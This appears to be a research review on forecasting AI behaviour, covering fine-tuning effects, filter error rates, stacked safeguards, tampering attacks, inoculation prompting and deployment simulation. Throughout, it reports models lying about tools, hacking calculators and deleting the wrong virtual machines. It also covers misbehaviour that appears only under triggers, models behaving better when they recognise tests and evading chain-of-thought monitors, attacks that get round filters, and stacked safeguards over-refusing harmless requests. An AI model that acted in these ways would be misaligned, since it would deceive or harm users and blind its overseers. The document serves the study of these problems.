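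The method assumes that fine-tuning a model on maths will affect how it handles engineering more if it uses the same features for both subjects. When Zhang and colleagues actually fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems, 57 of the 100 features from the first step were among the 100 that changed most. Chance alone would produce less than one match on average, because the autoencoder has 28,672 features.

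For several models and training sets, the transferability score had a correlation above 0.7 with the size of the change in test results. But Zhang and colleagues calculated this correlation only for the subjects whose results had changed the most or the least. Leaving out the subjects in between tends to raise a correlation, and they could choose which subjects to include only after fine-tuning. The score also doesn't show whether results will improve or worsen. On most subjects the models got worse, with Qwen losing 9.8 points on engineering and 0.19 on law. The method also worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where the examples in the prompt didn't reveal the right features.

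*What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) describes a way to forecast which questions a model will start getting wrong after fine-tuning. A developer collects the questions the model gets wrong on a new task and fine-tunes a separate copy to correct each one. The developer then tests each copy on older questions that the original model answered correctly. Each pair of a correction and an older question becomes a record labelled "forgotten" or "remembered", and a forecasting model can learn from these records. A fair test of the forecasting model would hold out all the records for some corrections, because the records for one correction come from the same fine-tune.

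### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

In-context examples can show which features a fine-tune will change, but they predict its broader effects on behaviour poorly. For instance, emergent misalignment appears when a model trains on bad examples but not when the same kind of examples appear in its prompt. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes weights the model uses for every question, while a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can treat the examples as a pattern for similar questions and answer others as usual.

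Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to close this gap by training a model to predict the effects of its own fine-tuning. They used 100 areas of advice, with slightly harmful answers in each. They would fine-tune a copy of the model on one area, such as careers, and record its answers to questions about another, such as finance. They then showed the original model some of the careers examples and a finance question, and trained it to give the fine-tuned copy's answer.

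The researchers trained the predictor on all 2,500 combinations of 50 areas and kept the other 50 areas for testing. Some test combinations paired a familiar fine-tune with new questions. The others came from 50 held-out interventions, meaning fine-tunes that the predictor had not learnt from. A language model rated how evil each answer was, from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of the predicted and actual answers.

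One baseline was the original model with the examples in its prompt and no special training. Two others shuffled the fine-tuned models' real answers. The first swapped answers among different fine-tunes within the same question area, so it reflected the questions but ignored the training data. The second kept the training data and ignored the question area. To beat both, a predictor has to learn how the training data and the question area interact.

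With 4 billion weights, the trained predictor beat all three baselines on every group of test combinations, but with 0.5 billion it did worse than both shuffled baselines. This was partly because its ratings were too high or too low overall. The small model's answers also depended very little on the area it had trained on, so fine-tuning had almost no effect to predict.

The success with 4 billion weights is good evidence that a model can learn to forecast the effects of a familiar kind of fine-tune on new subjects. The test was fairly easy, though, because all 100 areas involved bad advice. Someone who had seen a few cases could guess that bad careers advice would lead to bad finance advice. The researchers didn't compare their predictor with people.

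They also tried predicting changes in unrelated preferences and beliefs, which worked well for a model with 14 billion weights. Many of these effects were still easy to guess. For example, a model that dreams of being an artist also copes with stress through creative activities. The method can fail when the predictor has learnt only from other kinds of data. In one example, a model fine-tuned to give place names such as Danzig, the former German name of a Polish city, named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The original model, with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia, while the trained predictor answered Belgium and Montenegro.

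The researchers wanted to test the predictor on effects that surprise people, such as a model adopting a historical figure's views after learning harmless facts about that person. They couldn't reproduce any such effect in models with up to 14 billion weights, and suspect that these effects require larger models. If so, each record for that test would require fine-tuning a much larger model.

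## Can the effect of an added safeguard be predicted?

Testing a safeguard on stored data before switching it on can give a misleading forecast if the mix of requests later changes or attackers start looking for a way around it.

### Two rates for a review step

Suppose a developer adds a review step, in which a second call to a model checks each answer and may replace it. The step can correct a wrong answer, but it can also spoil a right one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives each possibility its own rate. If *c* is the share of wrong answers that the step corrects, *γ* the share of right answers that it spoils, and *p*₀ the share of answers that were right before the review, the share that is right afterwards is

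*p*₁ = *p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*c* − *p*₀*γ*

The table works this out for a step that corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

| Right before review | Gained by correction | Lost by spoiling | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 points | 2 points | 56% |
| 80% | 6 points | 4 points | 82% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 4.75 points | 91.75% |

The same step helps a weak model a lot but harms a very good one, which has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. At these rates of correcting and spoiling answers, the step stops helping when 86% of the answers are already right. A developer who measured a 16-point gain on a weak model would be badly wrong to expect the same gain on a better one, even though both rates stayed the same.

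Reitich applies the formula to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and went from 191 right to 183. The review could have corrected at most the 9 answers that were wrong at the start, so it spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. A developer can't work out from the totals alone how often the review corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, and has to record each answer before and after the review to find out.

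The formula makes a forecast when a developer applies the measured rates to new answers. For answers that someone has already checked, it only restates known results. Reitich tested such forecasts with small open models that solved arithmetic problems, then solved them again after reading a worked solution by another model or by the same one. Reitich fitted separate rates for each of five levels of complexity on two batches of problems and predicted the accuracy on a third. The average error was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when the worked solution came from the same model and 2.7 to 5.1 points when it came from a different one. The worst single prediction was off by 14.4 points.

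The forecasts got worse when the mix of problems changed. In one pairing, a single pair of rates for all levels predicted overall accuracy to within 0.8 points on the original mix, partly because errors at different levels cancelled out. When Reitich used problems of only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points. Separate rates help only if the developer can tell the groups apart. On ordinary school maths problems, features such as the length of the question barely separated cases with different rates.

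All these tests kept the same review step and changed the problems, but a small change to the step can alter its rates. When Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28. When it also received help written by another model, it broke 100. A developer who gives a reviewer more information therefore has to measure the rates again. The forecast also depends on the accuracy before review on the new inputs, so after a fine-tune the developer must measure or predict that accuracy first.

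### How often will a filter block harmless requests?

A filter also has two error rates, the share of harmful requests it misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, and both depend on what people send. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters trained to enforce a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It reports that in automated tests they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. The filters raised refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

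Block rates vary widely between users, which that average doesn't show. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the system, reports that the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Suppose 1% of all harmless questions resemble the GPQA ones, and the filters block 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then about 0.36%. A forecast of that rate would be correct for the company, but it wouldn't help a chemist whose questions resemble the GPQA ones, because the filters would block about a quarter of them.

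Anthropic tested a later version of its constitutional classifiers in shadow mode, in which a filter processes real traffic but its decisions have no effect. The filter flagged only 0.05% of the traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* attributes this version's low compute use to a lightweight check of the model's activations, which passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A shadow test gives a better forecast than a benchmark because the requests are real. But the filter blocks nothing during the test, so the test can't measure how users will change their requests once blocking starts.

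The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard such forecasts are to check from outside. Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the safeguards and switch to a weaker model. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), users were reporting many false alarms within hours, among them an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. These reports don't refute the forecast, because even if it was right, a great many people would have triggered the safeguards, and biologists far more often than most. Checking the forecast would require the rate measured across all sessions before Anthropic adjusted the filters.

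Statistical methods can guarantee a false-alarm rate in advance, but only if the mix of inputs stays the same. *ConformalGuard* (2026) studies one such method, conformal calibration. Suppose a developer scores 999 harmless messages for how suspicious they look, then blocks any new message that scores above the tenth highest. If the next harmless message comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being blocked. The guarantee no longer holds if later messages look different. Even a small increase in the rate matters at scale, since an email filter that wrongly flags 500 messages a day at 1% would flag 750 at 1.5%.

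Tests with few cases can miss even a fault that recurs every day. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a checker that looks for made-up content in an AI agent's output. In offline tests it caught all six faulty cases and raised no alarm on four good ones, but four good cases were far too few to support a confident forecast. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised a false alarm about star ratings that roughly ten sources repeated in the same format. The developers fixed this, and the checker raised no alarms for the next 26 days. That is good evidence against another daily false alarm, but it doesn't show that the checker catches real faults in use.

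### When two filters miss the same requests

Developers often stack several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, will get past both. If 5% actually do, the forecast was five times too low. In general, for miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

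where *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. In this example *ρ* is only 0.44, so a moderate correlation is enough to spoil the forecast.

This can happen even if the filters have different designs. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise. Each filter misses 70% of the hard ones and one in 30 of the others, so it misses 10% overall. Even if the filters' errors on any given request are independent, both filters will miss 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × (1/30)² = 5% of harmful requests.

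*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. The test used 560 dangerous actions. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models that judged the actions. The table counts an action as stopped if the safeguard blocked it or referred it to a person.

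| Pair | Missed by each alone | Forecast if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The forecast was almost five times too low for the two judges and nearly exact for the mixed pair. The mixed-pair result is based on only seven shared misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also ran a statistical test designed to establish independence, but it failed to do so. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help, since a DeepSeek judge shared about as many misses with the other judges as judges from a single company shared with each other.

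A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it would add to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals counted as misses, but they stopped nothing that any panel of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the cases that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions but caught two or three that each panel had missed. A developer can forecast what a new filter will add by testing it on the cases that the existing safeguards miss.

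The results also depended on how Yang counted referrals. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral counted as a stop and 9.8% if it did not. The figure that applies depends on how well the human reviewers do their job, which the study didn't measure. The rule list missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the three collections but 52.9% in the third, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for.

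Stacking safeguards can also produce refusals that no single safeguard would cause. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and sent it 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. When they tested the safeguards separately, at least one refused in 60 cases. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer, so their effects can combine. On another 400 harmless requests, the forecast refusal rate was 90% and the measured rate was 99.5%. For the first set, assuming that the safeguards refused independently would have given a forecast of 81%, close to the measured 83%, but only because two errors nearly cancelled out. The safeguards tended to refuse the same requests, which lowered the total, and their interaction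 raised it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed made a similar comparison for attacks. They left out the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, because it blocked nearly everything. Attacks on each of the other six safeguards separately suggested that 47% of harmful requests would get past all six, but an attack on the combined stack succeeded for 57%. Part of this gap may exist because chance failures made the forecast overstate the protection. The attack searches partly at random, so it can fail even against a useless safeguard, and a request counted as blocked if any of the six attacks failed. Without any safeguard, a single run succeeded for about 74% of the requests, but the measured correlation between runs implies that two runs would both succeed for only about 67%.

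### Attackers adapt

Yang's set of actions was fixed, and nobody rewrote them to get past the safeguards. Real attackers rewrite their attacks and keep whatever works, so Lucas's objection to economic forecasts applies here too. A fixed set of attacks usually makes a safeguard look more effective than it is, especially if the safeguard's designers had similar attacks in mind.

One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It blocked all 100 prompts from an automated attack that produces odd-looking text, but none of the 100 from an attack that produces ordinary sentences. A developer could have predicted complete protection or none, depending on which attack they tested. Another safeguard, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the reworded ones. The guard model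 did much better, cutting the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%, but a different type of attack still succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

A safeguard's effect also depends on how many times an attacker tries. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Attempts by the same person are rarely independent, so the real figure could be lower, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. A forecast for a safeguard should therefore give a rate, the number of attempts it allows for, and what the attacker knows.

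### Using stronger tests to forecast unseen attacks

Developers can't test a safeguard against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but they can test it against attacks stronger than those they expect, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above the expected ones. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by changing the model's weights or activations as well as varying the prompts. Users of a closed model can't make such changes, so a safeguard that withstands them may also withstand new prompts.

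They tested the idea on unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make 64 models that had lost knowledge of dangerous biology, and added one published model. They attacked each model with six kinds of tampering and five methods that change only the prompt. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology that some of these models answered correctly. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%.

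| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge gave the most cautious estimates. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that the researchers who built the defences could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so it usually, but not always, gave a safe upper estimate of how well that attack would work.

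A cautious estimate can be far from accurate. For representation rerouting, tampering indicated that an attack might gain 40 percentage points, but the best prompt attack gained only 2. Tampering also made random misdirection look safer than rerouting, although prompt attacks were more effective against random misdirection. The last method in the table resisted tampering best, but mostly because the model had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

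Milder tampering was a better predictor of which models would be most vulnerable. Success rates for prompt attacks correlated with those for small disturbances of the activations, removal of the least important weights, and brief training on harmless text. The correlations were weaker for the institute's secret attack, and only removing weights and training on harmless text remained clearly informative.

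Che and colleagues also made forecasts for held-out interventions. They fitted a formula to the attack results for all unlearning methods except one, then predicted how well the most successful prompt attack would work on models made with the remaining method. With four test results as inputs, adding tampering tests to prompt tests raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. This design is stronger than most in the field, but the 65 models include many saved copies from the same training runs and cover only eight or nine interventions, all on one original model. The prompt attacks also resembled one another, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, which makes any one of them easier to predict than a new kind of attack.

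Che and colleagues' forecasts were weaker when they tried to predict scores on a separate biology test from the institute. After they accounted for each model's score on the original questions, the results of most kinds of tampering added little to the prediction. A test that predicts how well a new attack will recover one kind of knowledge may therefore not help much in predicting how well it will recover another.

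The strength of the tampering matters too. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They then picked the setting that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, every model's worst score was above 0.74, including those of five models that their makers had trained specially to resist attacks.

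Hossain and colleagues then showed how a weak test produces a bad forecast. They tuned a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B against a limited fine-tuning attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful. Booster reduced the model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. But under a full-strength attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82. They also cite a review which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while independent testers usually break the best defences within several hundred.

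Even ordinary safety and instruction training affected resistance to tampering differently across model families. Qwen3 models that had this training were somewhat less harmful after tampering than those without it. Llama 3 models that had it were more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful requests once their refusals were gone.

### Mitigations that hide misbehaviour

Some safeguards used during fine-tuning are meant to prevent side effects such as emergent misalignment. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, for example by stating that cheating on a coding task is allowed. This is meant to let the model learn the behaviour without becoming more malicious in general, since a helpful assistant might also cheat if told it may. After training, the developer removes the instruction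 and hopes the behaviour disappears too.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested inoculation prompting in *Conditional misalignment* on three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. The models appeared aligned on the standard questions. But the inoculation instruction itself brought the misaligned behaviour back, as did harmless system prompts with a similar form, and even ones with the opposite meaning. This effect was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, but it did not vanish. That matters for real products because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its own models, where the model being trained produces the answers.

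Mixing in harmless data from the start hid the misalignment, as training on it afterwards had done. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers in various proportions. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. With the same system prompt, the rate was already 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. A developer who used the standard result to predict the rate for all users would have underestimated it by a factor of more than 50 for those with prompts like this one.

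Fitting a curve to the proportion of bad data would not have been reliable either. The average rate with the coding prompt rose steadily as the share of insecure code increased, but the rates on some questions rose and then fell. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three proportions and found differences too large to be due to chance.

Presenting the insecure code as material for a security class was also less effective than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on such data became misaligned when the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose.

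These mitigations often remove misbehaviour from ordinary conversations and can make it rarer even when a trigger is present. A developer who has the training data can also look for likely triggers by adding the data's formats, subjects and instructions to the test prompts. This would have caught the coding prompt and the educational one. It is less likely to catch an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training, since a developer would expect such an instruction to make the model safer.

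## Can misbehaviour after release be forecast before release?

A developer can run a finished model on any input before release, but still has to estimate how often it will misbehave with real users. Ordinary safety tests are a poor guide to this because testers usually write or choose prompts to be difficult. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative, deployment simulation, in which the developer takes conversations users had with the previous model and has the new model write the next reply.

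A new release combines many changes, such as new training data, different rewards and extra refusal training. Deployment simulation forecasts their combined effect. For the GPT-4o update, good results for the separate changes failed to predict that effect. The simulation can't show which change caused a problem. Because the developer has to train the model first, the method can predict how a finished model will behave in use, but not how an untried fine-tune would change a model.

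### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the full procedure:

1. Sample recent conversations at random, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
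3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each known behaviour. The share of simulated replies that show the behaviour is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have responded. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

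The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded some traffic, including business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the rest. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. For the deceptive behaviours, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

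Only the GPT-5.4 forecast was blind. Williams and colleagues simulated the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day, so the results could not have influenced the predictions. But OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model.

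### Better at directions than at rates

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

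With only 13 cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's success rate runs from about 67% to 99%. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, which is doubtful because they come from only three releases. The simulation got all four of the blind-forecast cases among the 13 right. Its lead over the older test, Challenging Prompts, also depends heavily on extremism. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it could never predict a change there, which accounts for three of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7.

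A developer can't tell before release which changes will be large. Of all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation predicted the direction of 20 correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because rates differ widely between behaviours (from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4) and common behaviours tend to stay common. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the previous model's rates have a correlation of 0.87 with the actual rates, almost the same as the 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts.

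The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The no-change baseline is the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 | Error of simulation | Error of no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
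| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which could not have been predicted from the old rate alone. Across all 20 behaviours, however, it did not beat the no-change baseline. Its predictions were closer for 11 behaviours, but its average log-likelihood was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The geometric mean error, calculated from the published rates, was a factor of 1.7 for the simulation and 1.8 for the baseline.

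OpenAI emphasises that the simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the baseline for 8 of 11 behaviours. It beat the baseline for only 3 of the 9 behaviours whose rates changed less. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the baseline predicts no change and so does well where rates change little. Still, developers most need to know about large changes, and the simulation detected several of them.

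It also estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did for six of nine behaviours. Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline, however, because the researchers had to convert its scores into rates by fitting a two-parameter line to only three earlier models. The advantage is also uncertain. It was not statistically significant for the forecasts registered before release (p = 0.13). The evidence was stronger after the update (p = 0.006), but weakened when the researchers corrected a mistake in the baseline (p = 0.047).

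### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and their automated search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in the traffic they studied, so the search has succeeded on just one behaviour, which was fairly common.

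The forecast for GPT-5.4 was badly wrong about the same behaviour, calculator hacking. It implied that the behaviour would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled. Chance can't explain the error, because a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases among 200,000 simulated replies, and the actual rate would have produced about 70.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had started with GPT-5.4 itself. This splits the error into two factors:

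forecast / actual = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / actual)

The first factor reflects how the conversations changed between the two models, since everything else is the same in both simulations. The second reflects differences between the simulated environment and the real product. If the forecast is 10, the second simulation gives 20 and the actual rate is 16, the factors are 10/20 = 0.5 and 20/16 = 1.25. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is 0.625 times the actual rate.

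The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

Before a release, a developer can check the environment by simulating the old model on that model's own conversations and comparing the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the known rates. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, the median error in this check was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But a good result for the old model doesn't guarantee one for the new model, which may use its tools differently.

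Changes in the conversations are harder to fix. Behaviour rates often varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may have caused some of this. Using only the most recent conversations should help, unless a new feature attracts new kinds of requests. These tests covered only successive models of one series.

OpenAI has published forecasts for later models, but outsiders can't yet tell how accurate they were. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 56 in 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy, not counting the effect of safeguards outside the model. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the April forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates. It then forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6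 model. It reported no significant change from GPT-5.5, so most of the drop from 56 must come from the new measurements. Forecasts can't test the method until they can be compared with actual rates, and OpenAI says it will make such comparisons a priority.

### Simulating a coding agent's tools

The environment matters most for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Each call depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. A developer can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it might do the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

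Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could look at four things:

- the original task, including the real responses to the tool calls the old model made
- a copy of the code as it stood at that time, in which it could run commands
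- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only versions of network services

To measure realism, a third model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had adjusted both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so these results don't come from a test on fresh conditions. In the GPT-5.6 card, a newer judge model picked the simulated continuation 42% of the time. The record of the original task helps less if the new model approaches the task differently, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

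One forecast for coding agents has had some confirmation. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated its use inside the company and predicted that severe misbehaviour would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour means actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others, stopped their running programs and deleted working files. However, some of the conversations in the simulation came from employees using an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on conversations with the previous model.

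OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor that raises these flags relies on the chain of thought. According to the card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there, so part of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour.

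### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent private conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, the average multiplicative error of their forecasts rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

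Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 behaviours. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Such forecasts can separate rare behaviours from common ones, but they are too imprecise to use for a release limit. The test also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use, even though the public chats it used were written before that behaviour existed.

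The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. The average error was about 37 times larger, probably because of a few very large misses. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't easily tell that the model was uncertain.

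### When a model recognises a test

Tests can underestimate how often a model will misbehave after release if it behaves better when it identifies a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves on prompts it identifies as tests and misbehaves on 2% of the rest. If it identifies 99% of test prompts correctly and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its misbehaviour rate is 0.02% in testing and 1.9% in use, which is 95 times higher.

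Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the chain of thought for explicit statements that someone was evaluating the model's alignment. They also looked for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how the model is being graded or supervised.

| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming |
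|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

The model classified simulated conversations as tests only slightly more often than real ones, which gives them a clear advantage over purpose-built tests. But recognising a test doesn't always affect behaviour. The model also classified 99.9% of problems from a school maths competition as tests, where it has little reason to behave differently. In the tests for scheming, however, a monitor judged that the model's awareness of being tested often influenced its decisions.

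Future models may be harder to assess. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Simulated deployment avoids most of the cues that a model could use to recognise a test, but it still depends on a grader noticing the misbehaviour.

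### Behaviours too rare to sample

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's scale, a much rarer behaviour could happen every day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate to failures that never appear in testing. They estimate each prompt's probability *p* of producing a harmful answer, rather than only recording whether it produced one. This probability can be one in a million for a prompt that the model seems to refuse every time. They then measure how the highest values of *p* grow as they test more prompts.

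The method first converts each probability into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

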